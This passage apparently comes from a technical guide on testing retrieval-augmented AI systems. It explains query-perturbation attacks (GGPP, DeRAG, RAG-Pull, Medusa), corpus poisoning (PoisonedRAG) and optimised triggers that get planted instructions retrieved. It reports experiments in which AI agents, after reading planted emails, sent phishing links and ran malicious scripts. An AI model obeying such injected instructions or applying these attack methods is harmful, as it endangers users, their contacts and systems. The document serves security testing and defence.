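| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
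| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Accuracy is the same for all three wordings because each change from right to wrong is balanced by a change from wrong to right. But the answers to three of the five questions depend on the wording, and the model answers only question 1 correctly every time.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this pattern prompt multiplicity and measure it as

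ambiguity = (questions whose answer changes between wordings) / (all questions)

In the example, ambiguity is 3/5, or 60%. The measure does not show whether a question is ambiguous in the everyday sense. It also counts a change from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect accuracy.

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on multiple-choice benchmarks. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the order of the answer options without rewording the question. Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points, but its answer changed on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, and its answer changed on 31.0%. The Wiki-FACTOR test, in which a model chooses the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, is closer to a test of wording because it used ten paraphrases of each item. The share of items on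 which a model's answer changed ranged from 37% to 48%, while the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 1.6 points.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Adding more wordings can't lower ambiguity, because a question counts as ambiguous if even one wording produces a different answer. A figure from 50 variants is therefore not comparable with one from ten.

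Ganesh and colleagues then added a BM25 retriever to two of the benchmarks, Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER (which consists of claims to check against Wikipedia). With retrieval, more questions consistently received a correct answer. But many that had consistently received a wrong answer now received different answers depending on the paraphrase, which the researchers attribute to the retriever finding different documents.

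One item concerned the year a bar owner named Tarracino retired. Without retrieval, the model usually chose 1992, which was wrong. With retrieval, some paraphrases led the system to a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model changed its answer. Other paraphrases did not turn up the document, and the model kept its old answer. Retrieval made the model right more often, but it lowered the chance that two random paraphrases would produce the same answer from 0.82 to 0.45.

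The evidence that changes in the retrieved document caused the inconsistent answers is good for Wiki-FACTOR but weak for FEVER. On Wiki-FACTOR, the document varied for 69% to 75% of questions with inconsistent answers, compared with 24% to 29% of questions with consistently correct answers. On FEVER, it varied for at least 80% of questions in every group, and for two models it varied less often for questions with inconsistent answers. Ganesh and colleagues also did not check that the paraphrases kept their original meaning.

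A tester can detect this kind of instability by recording, for each question, which documents the system retrieved and whether the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Running the unchanged question several times shows how much the answers vary without any rewording.

### Emoticons and other symbols

People also put symbols in questions, especially when they paste text from social media. *EmoRAG* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single emoticon (a face built from punctuation marks) can make a system almost certain to retrieve irrelevant text. This result requires an attacker, because the researchers first planted five texts containing the same emoticon in the corpus.

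Queries containing the emoticon retrieved nearly all of the planted texts, and queries without it retrieved none. The effect disappeared when the query and the planted texts contained different emoticons. About 83% of the 96 emoticons tested worked, but emojis, which are small pictures, were much less effective. An emoticon at the start of the query had a strong effect, while one placed only at the end had little.

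Zhou and colleagues suggest that emoticons are rare in the training data, so embedding models place them far from ordinary words and close to one another. The models can then treat two texts that share an emoticon as similar, whatever else the texts contain. In a separate test on four datasets, emoticons in the query also made relevant documents rank lower. This result applies to ordinary users, whereas the near-100% figures were measured with both an altered query and planted text.

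### What these tests reveal about an attacker

The failures found with random variants are a minimum estimate of those an attacker could cause by choosing the wording. In the five-question example, accuracy is 60% for every wording, but an attacker who can try all three and pick the worst one for each question can make the system fail on four of the five. A tester can calculate this worst-case accuracy from existing results by counting a question as correct only if the system answers it correctly for every variant. Like ambiguity, worst-case accuracy depends on the number of variants.

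The estimate counts all failures together, whether or not they give the attacker the intended result. If the attacker wants the assistant to tell the employee that her deadline is 90 days, an incorrect answer of 14 days is a failed attack, but a robustness test would still count it as an error. Researchers therefore need to measure the success rate of a targeted attack separately.

A retriever that scores well when tested with typos and polite phrases may still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. These variants are a small sample of the possible changes, and an attacker with access to the embedding model can search for a prefix that does far more damage.

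Sensitivity to wording can also hinder an attacker who plants text in the corpus. A planted passage may rank first for one phrasing of a question and fall outside the top k for another, and the attacker usually can't control how people will ask. A retrieval test that uses a single phrasing per question can therefore overstate or understate how often real users' questions would retrieve the passage.

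## Searching for a query change that misdirects retrieval

A typo moves a query's vector in an arbitrary direction, but an attacker who can run the embedding model can choose the direction. *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) opened this line of research with Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP), which searches for a few tokens to place in front of a question so that the retriever returns a passage the attacker has chosen.

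The chosen passage is already in the corpus, so this attacker doesn't need to add any documents, unlike the attackers in PoisonedRAG and PIDP-Attack. The prefix also contains no instruction for the generator. The passage itself may be accurate. In one example, the user asks why the chemist Richard R. Ernst won the Nobel Prize, and the retriever returns a passage about why a different chemist won it.

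### Two conditions and a loss

A GGPP prefix must move the target passage into the top k and the correct passage out of it. If the correct passage stays, the generator receives both and can still answer correctly.

Each condition is either true or false, which makes them poor guides for a search. A prefix that lifts the target from rank 900 to rank 12 fails at k = 10, just like a prefix that does nothing. Hu and colleagues therefore minimise a loss, a number that falls gradually as the query's vector moves the right way. In its cosine form, the loss is

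L = 1 − cos(e′, M(a ‖ u)) + λ × cos(e, M(a ‖ u))

Here u is the user's question, a is the prefix, and M is the embedding model, so M(a ‖ u) is the vector of the question with the prefix in front. The target passage has the vector e′ and the correct passage has the vector e. The term 1 − cos(e′, M(a ‖ u)) is 0 when the prefixed question's vector points the same way as the target's, and it grows as the two diverge. The last term grows with the prefixed question's similarity to the correct passage. The weight λ, which is 1 by default, sets how much moving away from the correct passage counts relative to moving towards the target.

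In the earlier two-passage example, the question's vector (1, 0) points at 0 degrees, the correct passage A lies at about 26 degrees, and the wrong passage B lies at about 53. Turning the query past about 40 degrees, halfway between the passages, ranks B above A.

| Query turned by | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Loss (λ = 1) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | A |
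| 30° | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 | A |
| 50° | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.92 | B |
| 130° | −0.24 | 0.23 | 0.53 | B |

With k set to 1, turning the query by 50 degrees meets both conditions. But the loss is lowest at about 130 degrees, where the query has little similarity even to B. B still ranks above A there, but in a larger corpus many other passages would probably rank above B. A search that puts too much weight on moving away from the correct passage can therefore move the query past the target passage.

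Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied λ on one dataset with one model. The target ranked first for 37.4% of queries at λ = 0.1, 40.1% at 0.5, 30.6% at 1 and 16.6% at 2. Their main results use λ = 1, so the result for that dataset and model is lower than the method could achieve. This experiment used a second form of the loss, which replaces cosine similarity with the mean squared difference between vectors and limits how much a very large distance can contribute. They used this form for three of their four embedding models and the cosine form for the fourth.

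### Finding the tokens

Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²² possible five-token prefixes. GGPP makes the search manageable by starting from a good guess.

To form the guess, the software embeds the target passage, then masks one word at a time and embeds the passage again. The further the vector moves, the more that word matters to the passage's position. Suppose the attacker wants the employee's question about her train fare to retrieve the contractor policy. Masking "contractor" would probably move that policy's vector much further than masking "the". The words that move the vector furthest become the starting prefix.

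The second stage improves the prefix by swapping tokens. The gradient of the loss shows which replacement tokens are likely to reduce the loss at each position in the prefix. This is an estimate, because a gradient describes very small changes and swapping a token is a large one. The software therefore picks replacements at random from the most promising candidates, embeds the new text and computes the actual loss. It keeps a swap only if it lowers the loss, and it stops when both retrieval conditions hold.

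Hu and colleagues took this stage from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding text that jailbreaks a language model, or gets it to produce output its safety training should prevent. GGPP searches for a prompt whose embedding falls in a certain region, rather than one that makes certain output more likely, as GCG does.

### Results on four small corpora

Hu and colleagues used templates to turn records of film professionals from IMDB, basketball players, books and Nobel Prize winners into passages and questions, with 1,000 entries in each dataset. Three of the embedding models, GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, were text generators, and the researchers averaged the values in each model's last layer to get an embedding. The fourth, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, was a leading text embedding model.

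They kept only the queries for which the retriever originally returned the correct passage, but did not check whether the generator then answered correctly. The number of queries removed varied widely from model to model. On IMDB, GPT-J-6B retrieved the correct passage in its top ten for 51.5% of questions, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral did so for all of them. The models' success rates are therefore measured on different sets of questions.

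The table shows how often the target passage ranked first and how often it was in the top ten, in per cent.

| Dataset | GPT-J-6B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | SFR-Embedding-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 68.4 / 88.6 | 30.6 / 41.6 | 29.8 / 45.7 | 22.5 / 22.5 |
| Basketball players | 31.3 / 59.6 | 11.3 / 29.6 | 25.5 / 52.6 | 28.5 / 28.9 |
| Books | 43.3 / 63.8 | 38.1 / 58.8 | 25.3 / 61.8 | 18.7 / 19.8 |
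| Nobel winners | 60.2 / 77.9 | 28.8 / 50.0 | 29.6 / 65.0 | 71.6 / 71.6 |

GPT-J-6B was the easiest of the three text generators to mislead on every dataset. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its having the fewest parameters. Zhou and colleagues, who tested emoticons, report that larger embedding models were slightly more vulnerable, so size alone does not reliably predict how easily a model is misled.

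A better retriever could still be misdirected. SFR-Embedding-Mistral found nearly every correct passage before the attack, yet on the Nobel data the attack moved the target to first place for 71.6% of queries. This retriever's rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because the attack needed a ten-token prefix instead of five and used the cosine loss. When the target didn't reach first place, it rarely reached the top ten.

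For comparison, Hu and colleagues adapted GCG to minimise the distance between the query and the target passage. On IMDB with Mistral-7B, GCG put the target first for 2.0% of queries, compared with 30.6% for GGPP. Universal Adversarial Triggers, an older method they also adapted, did so for 0.8%. GCG lacked both the informed starting prefix and the push away from the correct passage, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The starting prefix probably accounts for most of the gap, since GGPP did even better when the push was weak (λ = 0.1). However, the only direct evidence for the prefix's effect is a plot for a single query, in which the distance to the target fell faster with the informed start.

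These rates measure only where the target passage ranked, not how often the correct passage left the top ten or the system's final answer changed. Hu and colleagues measured answers on a separate set of 300 questions about celebrities' occupations, but they tested the language models without retrieval. In that test, telling the model to ignore irrelevant information protected Mistral-7B considerably and the other two models much less. A prefix optimised with that instruction included could work despite it.

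It's also debatable whether every successful attack shows a failure of the retriever. One published prefix for the Nobel data contains the target laureate's full name. A query that names two chemists reasonably matches a passage about either, so a retriever that ranks a passage about the second chemist highly is working normally. A tester could identify such cases by comparing each optimised prefix with a simple one that names the subject of the target passage.

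### Detecting the prefix from a model's activations

Hu and colleagues also examined what the prefix does inside an embedding model. They ran GPT-J-6B repeatedly, corrupting its internal values and then restoring a few at a time to find which carried information about the question. A GGPP prefix changed this pattern, especially for the tokens of the person's name. The researchers then trained two probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal values as input, to recognise such changes.

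The SATe probe uses attention weights, which determine how much each token affects the processing of every other token. It adapts an earlier probe that predicted factual errors from the attention on key parts of a question. SATe uses the weights from every layer, about 11.3 million values per query for Mistral-7B. The ACT probe uses only the neuron activations in the last layer, about 430,000 values. It applies logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these values into a probability.

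For each dataset, the test used 100 queries with GGPP prefixes and 100 control queries. The control prefixes were equally long but consisted of words from the correct passage, so they didn't disturb retrieval. The researchers trained the probes on 60% of the queries, tested them on the other 40%, and averaged ten runs. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen control. Across the datasets and models, it ranged from 91.3% to 100% for SATe and from 86.4% to 100% for ACT. On Mistral-7B, ACT took 2.4 milliseconds per query and SATe took 58.5.

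These results are hard to apply to real traffic because every control query had a prefix made of relevant words, and none was an ordinary question with a typo or a harmless aside. A probe could do well on this test by recognising odd strings of tokens, whether or not they misdirect retrieval. The test shows that the probe can tell the two kinds of prefix apart, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary users the probe would block.

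Even the measured error rate would be a problem if attacks were rare. With Mistral-7B on IMDB, 97.6% of ACT's alarms were correct and it caught 96.2% of the attacks. Since half of the queries were attacks, it must have flagged about 2.4% of the controls. If only one query in 1,000 were an attack, about 24 of every 25 alarms would be false. Hu and colleagues also didn't test the probes against an adaptive attacker, who knows about them and takes them into account when optimising the prefix.

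### What the attacker needs

GGPP requires white-box access to the embedding model, which is realistic if the operator uses a model that anyone can download. The attacker also needs the text of both the target passage and the correct one. Hu and colleagues argue that the attack is practical because it doesn't require access to the rest of the corpus. But an attacker who can't see the ranking can't tell when the prefix has met the two conditions, since that depends on every other passage.

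Timing is another obstacle because each prefix is specific to one question. The attacker has to obtain the question, search for a new prefix and add it to the query before the retriever receives it. PIDP-Attack avoids this problem with a fixed suffix, but only because it also uses planted text.

The corpora may also have made the attack easier. Passages written from one template differ mainly in names, dates and achievements, so their vectors probably lie close together, and a small shift in the query's vector can change their ranking. In the paper's IMDB example, the question is about Fred Astaire, but the passage labelled as the original result is about Randolph Scott, another actor who died in 1987. A more varied corpus might require a larger shift, and a corpus of millions of documents would contain more passages to outrank. The embedding models date from 2021 to 2024, so the success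 rates are a poor estimate of how well the attack would work on a current system. The principle does not depend on those models, and later researchers have applied it to others.

### Searching without gradients

In their survey, Xu and colleagues group GGPP with two later query-side attacks, RAG-Pull and Medusa. The later attacks mainly reduce the access the attacker needs.

Wang and Yu (2025), in *DeRAG*, replaced the gradient with differential evolution. This method keeps a set of candidate suffixes, combines them to make new ones, and retains whichever have the lower loss:

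L(s) = max(0, τₖ − cos(M(q ‖ s), e′))

Here s is the suffix, q is the question, and τₖ is the similarity of the k-th ranked passage. The loss reaches 0 as soon as the target is in the top k. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights. Wang and Yu call the attack black-box, even though it requires similarity scores for the target and its competitors, which a chatbot normally doesn't show its users.

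Wang and Yu compared their method, DeRAG, with GGPP and with random suffixes on 1,000 documents and 100 queries from each of four datasets, including SciFact (scientific claims) and FiQA (financial questions). The table shows how often, as a percentage, the target ranked first for the version of DeRAG that lengthens the suffix only when necessary.

| Dataset | DeRAG | GGPP | Random suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
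| SciFact | 19.8 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| FiQA | 12.6 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| FEVER | 18.5 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| MS MARCO | 57.0 | 83.0 | 34.0 |

DeRAG did slightly better than GGPP on three datasets, but each had only about 100 queries, so the gaps of two to six points could be chance. GGPP did much better on MS MARCO. Even a random suffix put the target first a third of the time on that dataset, so a large part of the success there didn't depend on optimisation. The retriever was a basic BERT model that hadn't been trained for retrieval. GGPP's success rate on FEVER was 54.5% for the top ten but 40.8% for the top twenty. Any target in the top ten is also in the top twenty, so the two figures must come from separate runs, or one of them is wrong.

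Against BM25, a keyword search method, DeRAG put the target first for 25% to 71% of queries, a higher share than against the embedding model on every dataset. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, so adding a few distinctive words from the target to the query can raise the target's score directly.

The position of the added tokens mattered for some questions. On FiQA, a prefix and a suffix each put the target first for 31 of 100 queries, but at least one worked for 45, so testing only prefixes would underestimate the attack. Zhou and colleagues suggested that emoticons work best at the start of a query because they shift the position of every later token. Optimised tokens don't seem less effective at the end.

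### From the wrong passage to the wrong answer

Wang and Yu also measured final answers, which Hu and colleagues had not done for a system with retrieval. They used 500 questions each from SQuAD and Natural Questions, gave the generator the top ten chunks, and tried to get an unrelated chunk into those ten. On Natural Questions, they succeeded for 99.8% of questions, but the share of exactly correct answers fell only from 78.2% to 66.6%. On SQuAD, they succeeded for 53.4% of questions, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 32.2% to 23.6%.

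One irrelevant chunk often did no harm because the generator usually had other chunks to rely on. The experiment did not test random suffixes for comparison, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the strange tokens added to the question rather than from the inserted chunk. Because the chunk was unrelated to the question, these figures measure how much the attack damaged the answers, not whether it could control them.

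*RAG-Pull* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) tests an attack with a more specific aim, getting a coding assistant to include malicious code in its answer. It also proposes a plausible way to alter someone else's query. Some websites rewrite a programmer's request to get better results from a language model, and a malicious site could insert invisible characters as it does so. Stambolic and colleagues used differential evolution to choose the characters, with the same pull and push as GGPP's loss. The attacker also has to place the malicious code in a repository that the assistant searches.

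When the attack changed only the query, success at k = 1 depended heavily on the target. The malicious snippet ranked first for 99.6% of queries in a Java dataset and 3.9% in a general Python dataset. In a third dataset, the rate ranged from 0% to 25.6% across four snippets, and the snippet with the highest rate had already ranked well for many of the original queries. Stambolic and colleagues can't fully explain the Java result but suggest the shorter, more uniform Java questions may have been easier to move.

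For Java, the generator reproduced the malicious code for 62.8% of queries when it received one snippet but only 3.4% when it received three, even though the malicious snippet ranked in the top three for 99.6%. With three snippets, the generator could use harmless code from the other two. This strongly supports GGPP's second condition, since a target passage has much less effect when useful passages remain beside it. A retrieval success rate at k = 3 can therefore greatly overstate the danger to users.

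The attack works only if the embedding model's tokeniser keeps the invisible characters. An operator can remove them before embedding the query, which is much easier than recognising a prefix made of ordinary words.

### Altered images

In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to medical systems that use an X-ray as the query and retrieve written reports. They made small changes to the pixels of 100 normal chest X-rays to move each image's vector towards reports of a disease and away from the correct report. Their attacker can't inspect the retriever, so they optimise the changes on several similar models in the hope that the changes will also mislead the real one.

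An attack succeeded if a language model judged that the generated report described the chosen disease. The table shows the success rates for pneumonia with one generator, LLaVA-Med, when each pixel could change by at most 2, 8 or 32 steps on a scale of 255.

| Retriever | 2 steps | 8 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| BiomedCLIP | 48% | 66% | 93% |
| MONET | 14% | 63% | 87% |

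Two earlier methods also reached at least 95% on PMC-CLIP with the smallest change, which means this retriever was easy to mislead and the results on it are little evidence of how well Medusa works. Medusa's task was also easier than GGPP's. The attacker needed only to get any one of 1,000 pneumonia reports retrieved from a corpus that also held 1,000 normal reports, whereas GGPP had to promote one particular passage out of 1,000.

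In Medusa, Shang and colleagues suggest that patients might attack their own queries to get a false diagnosis, then use it to claim insurance money or accuse a hospital of an error.

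## Testing whether planted text is retrieved

An attacker who can't alter the user's question can plant a document that ranks highly for it. To test retrieval alone, a tester adds the document to the corpus, asks the question and records whether the document is in the top k results.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a planted text to succeed. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks in the top k for the target question. The generation condition is that a language model gives the attacker's false answer when the planted text is its only context.

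The conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would rank highly, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text P from two pieces:

P = S ‖ I

The piece I states the false answer, and the piece S raises the planted text's retrieval ranking. GPT-4 wrote piece I after being given the question and the false answer and asked for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a model to that answer. Each passage was tested on a model and replaced with a new one if it failed, which took between one and three attempts on average.

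The black-box attacker uses the target question itself as S, which makes S very similar to the question. The white-box attacker starts from the question and uses the retriever's gradients to choose replacement tokens that increase the similarity. In the travel example, the black-box attacker's text would repeat the employee's question about her train fare and then state that the deadline is 90 days.

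Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, with corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They planted five texts for each question, and the retriever returned the top five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. With seven other generators, the rates ranged from 88% to 98%. White-box access to the retriever did not consistently improve the success rate.

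They also planted other kinds of text to see what each piece contributed. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of retrieved passages that were planted, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
| False passage only | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| Question, then false passage | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |
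| Instruction that quotes the question | 73 / 62 | 99 / 93 | 75 / 71 |

Planted text containing only the question was almost always retrieved but had almost no effect on answers. On HotpotQA, the false passage was retrieved just as often without the question in front of it, and on the other two datasets it still often reached the top five results. A text about the right subject can therefore rank highly even if the attacker does nothing to improve its ranking.

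The number of planted texts matters too. With five planted texts and k at 5, the attacker can fill the whole context, leaving the generator no correct passage to compare. When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50 on HotpotQA, planted texts made up about a tenth of the context and the success rate fell to 41%, which is still high but less than half the headline figure. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question, and argues that this is more feasible and harder to notice.

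Corpus poisoning was a forerunner of PoisonedRAG. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, optimised passages to rank highly for many questions at once. Against retrievers trained on labelled questions, the attack succeeded more than half the time with up to 500 planted passages (less than 0.02% of the corpus). The passages also worked on questions the attacker hadn't seen, and in corpora on other subjects, such as financial documents. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the method assumes access to a complete set of training questions.

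Corpus poisoning targets only the retriever. When Zou and colleagues tested it on their three datasets, at least 97% of the retrieved passages were planted. But the generator gave the attacker's answer to only 1% to 3% of questions, because the planted passages were strings of tokens that didn't state that answer.

### Separating the trigger from the instruction

An instruction aimed at a language model usually has little to do with the user's question, so it's harder to get into the top k results than a false passage on the right subject. Many tests avoid this problem by guaranteeing that the instruction reaches the model. For example, the tester puts it in the user's latest email and has the user ask about the latest email, or builds a corpus that contains only the instruction.

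Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether such text would reach the model in response to ordinary questions. They divided the planted text into a trigger fragment x, which gets it retrieved, and an attack fragment D, which contains the instruction. The attacker writes D first and then searches for a short x to put in front of it. The aim is to maximise

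f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x ‖ D))

where q is the question the attacker expects, and E is the embedding model. The trigger has to make up for whatever D does to the vector, so the search always scores the two together.

Their attacker can't read the corpus, plants only one document, and can't access any model's weights. But the attacker can send text to the embedding model and get its vector back, which for a commercial model requires an account with the same provider. The attacker can then calculate f without contacting the victim's system, whereas DeRAG needs the similarity scores of competing documents.

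### The cross-entropy method

To find the trigger, Chang and colleagues adapted the cross-entropy method, an older technique for searching a very large set of possibilities by repeated sampling. The software keeps a table with the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position in the trigger. At first all tokens are equally likely. Each round then has four steps:

1. Sample 5,000 triggers from the table.
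2. Score each one by computing f.
3. Keep the best 20%.
4. Update the table so that tokens common among the best triggers become more likely.

The update for a token v at position i is

new pᵢ(v) = (1 − α) × old pᵢ(v) + α × (share of the best triggers with v at position i)

where α, set to 0.55, controls how quickly the table changes.

Suppose the vocabulary has only ten words, so each has an initial probability of 10%. About 500 of the 5,000 samples will start with "travel". If 300 of the best 1,000 (30%) start with it, its new probability is 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 30% = 21%. About twice as many triggers in the next round will then start with "travel". After 30 rounds and at most 150,000 calls to the embedding model, the software returns the best trigger it has found.

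Chang and colleagues also prove a theorem about this search. It assumes that the score is linear, meaning that it is a sum of separate contributions from each position:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Under this assumption, the search finds a trigger within a chosen margin ε of the best one of that length, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and the number of samples per round grows with log(1/δ).

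Real embedding models don't meet the assumption exactly, because the effect of one token depends on the others. Chang and colleagues defend it by noting that many models pool information from all the tokens, which makes word order less important. But tokens can still interact in a model that is insensitive to word order.

The theorem also seems to require that many tokens be nearly as good as the best one. If only one token in 50,000 helped at some position, a small sample would probably miss it, yet the number of samples in the theorem doesn't grow with the vocabulary. Even if the theorem holds, it guarantees only a high similarity to the question. The best ten-token trigger may still rank below several genuine documents and fall outside the top k. The evidence that the attack works therefore comes from the experiments.

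### Results on 11 datasets

The main experiment used 11 datasets from BEIR, a collection of retrieval benchmarks on subjects including medicine, finance and fact-checking. The corpora ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. Chang and colleagues chose 100 queries from each dataset, planted one document for each query and checked whether it was in the top five results. The attack fragment was an instruction for the generator to answer "Yes" to any question.

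Without a trigger, the planted document never reached the top five on any dataset. With a trigger of five to ten tokens, it nearly always reached the top five on seven datasets, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER. The attack was harder on MS MARCO and on ArguAna, which tests retrieval of counterarguments. With about 15 tokens, its success rate on these two typically exceeded 80% and sometimes reached 90%. The paper's claim of "near-100% retrieval" across all 11 datasets is therefore a little too strong.

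The finding that text without a trigger never reached the top five is also limited, because the attack fragment was the same for every query and unrelated to the subject of any of them. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, false passages written about the subject of the question often ranked in the top five without help. An attacker may be able to get an instruction retrieved in the same way by surrounding it with relevant text, as Aim Labs did with its long email in EchoLeak.

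Chang and colleagues compared their optimised triggers with PoisonedRAG's method of putting the question at the start of the planted text. The triggers did better at equal lengths, and on ArguAna, recall from repeating the question was only about 20%. But ArguAna's queries average 193 words, and the comparison covered prefixes of up to 20 tokens, which could hold only a small part of such a query.

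A trigger for one question cost about $0.21 with the cheapest commercial embedding models and at most $0.76 with the most expensive one tested. At the lower price, an attacker would pay about $21 to cover 100 questions. For three models that anyone can download, the search for a trigger took two to eight minutes on a single high-end graphics processor.

### Corpus competition

Corpus size had no visible effect on the attack. Planted documents reached the top five as easily among FEVER's 5.4 million documents as among NFCorpus's 36,000. The similarity of the genuine documents to the question mattered more. Chang and colleagues define the corpus competition level as the similarity between the question and the k-th best genuine document, the score a single planted document has to beat.

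On NFCorpus, a medical dataset, the competition level averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged about 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 for questions where it failed. A planted document with a similarity of 0.80 would therefore reach the top five for a question with a competition level of 0.75, but not for one at 0.82.

By definition, a planted document is retrieved only if it scores higher than the k-th best genuine one. In the experiment, triggers often couldn't reach a high enough similarity when the genuine documents closely matched the question. However, this comparison rests on averages and on the small number of queries where the attack failed.

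Suppose a retriever returns five documents. If a company has five versions of its travel policy, a planted document about train fares has to outrank at least one of them. If the handbook has only one sentence on the subject, the other four places go to less relevant documents, which are easier to displace. A tester can calculate the competition level for each question before planting anything, to find the most exposed questions. These levels can only be compared within one embedding model, because another model may give generally higher or lower similarities.

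### Guessing the wrong embedding model

The main experiment used one embedding model, GTE. Chang and colleagues tested seven others, including commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, but only on FiQA, the dataset of financial questions. Recall was 100% for all of them except OpenAI's, where it was 90%.

They also tested triggers made with one model on a retriever that used another. The table gives recall at 5, in per cent. The averages come from their published figures for each pair of models.

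| Retriever's model | Trigger made with the same model | Triggers made with the other seven: average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE | 100 | 46 | 40–60 |
| Contriever | 100 | 34 | 20–40 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100 | 91 | 90–100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 87 | 70–90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 81 | 70–100 |
| Alibaba (Qwen v4) | 100 | 81 | 60–100 |
| Voyage AI | 100 | 50 | 30–60 |
| OpenAI | 90 | 20 | 0–30 |

Every published figure for a pair is a multiple of ten, which suggests that each pair had only ten queries. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between OpenAI's model and the Qwen models is too large to dismiss.

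Chang and colleagues emphasise that triggers made with one Qwen model worked well on the others. However, triggers made with models outside the Qwen family also reached 60% to 100% recall on the Qwen models, so similarity within the family doesn't fully explain the result. The Qwen models seem to be easy targets in general. Triggers made with OpenAI's model averaged 74% recall across all eight models, while triggers made with other models rarely worked on OpenAI's.

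The results support Chang and colleagues' suspicion that an attacker needs to know the embedding model or make a good guess. A tester who makes triggers with the system's own model measures the worst case. Also testing triggers made with a different model would help estimate the risk from an outsider who doesn't know which model the system uses.

OpenAI's model was also unusually sensitive to the trigger's position. When Chang and colleagues moved a trigger from the start of the text to the 20th token, the model's recall fell from 80% to almost zero, while most other models still returned the text more than half the time. Scattering the trigger's tokens at random through the text left recall at 68% to 91% for six models but reduced it to 22% for Contriever and 6% for OpenAI's. This sensitivity is only a partial obstacle to an attacker, since a trigger optimised for the end of the text still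 reached 60% recall on OpenAI's model. But the attacker needs to know where the trigger will end up, which is harder if the system divides the document into chunks.

An attacker may also be able to reuse a trigger with a new instruction. Attaching a trigger to attack fragments it wasn't made for raised their similarity to the question from around −0.1 to as high as 0.76. Whether that is enough to reach the top five depends on how similar the other passages in the corpus are to the question.

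### From retrieval to the system's response

Chang and colleagues then tested whether generators followed the planted instruction, using Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna models with up to 32 billion parameters. A trial counted as a success if the system answered "Yes" with the planted document in the corpus but not without it.

The paper describes success rates as "often close to 1", but the published figures range from 10% to 100% and average about 65%. Retrieval alone doesn't explain the variation. Across the generators, the attack succeeded on average for 93% of queries on DBPedia, a dataset about people, places and other entities, and for 48% on FEVER, though retrieval was nearly perfect on both. Larger models were not consistently safer.

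A smaller test of PoisonedRAG used one planted document instead of five. Starting the document with the question gave a 58% success rate on Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same model and dataset with five documents. A two-token trigger also achieved 58%.

The last tests used AI agents, which can send emails and run programs as well as answer questions. The corpus was one user's mailbox from the Enron collection, a public archive of emails from a bankrupt energy company. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions about the mailbox, and Chang and colleagues planted one email for each question. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for planted emails that contained both a trigger and the user's question.

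| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Force a fixed answer | 16 | 4 |
| Add a phishing link to an outgoing email | 84 | 74 |
| Copy the planted instructions into an outgoing email | 18 | 64 |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98 | 84 |
| Run a malicious script (one agent) | 2 | 22 |
| Run a malicious script (several agents) | 80 | 36 |

The retriever returned the planted email at least 98% of the time in every row, so almost all the variation comes from what happened after retrieval. GPT-4o working alone almost never ran the script, but a team of GPT-4o agents ran it in 80% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted a script from a teammate and never saw the email it came from. They also changed the wording of the instruction for the team, so the difference may not be due to teamwork alone.

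The optimised trigger was often unnecessary for retrieval. Putting only the user's question in front of the instruction gave perfect recall in four of the five agent tests. In the fifth, which used the self-copying email, recall was 56% with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini.

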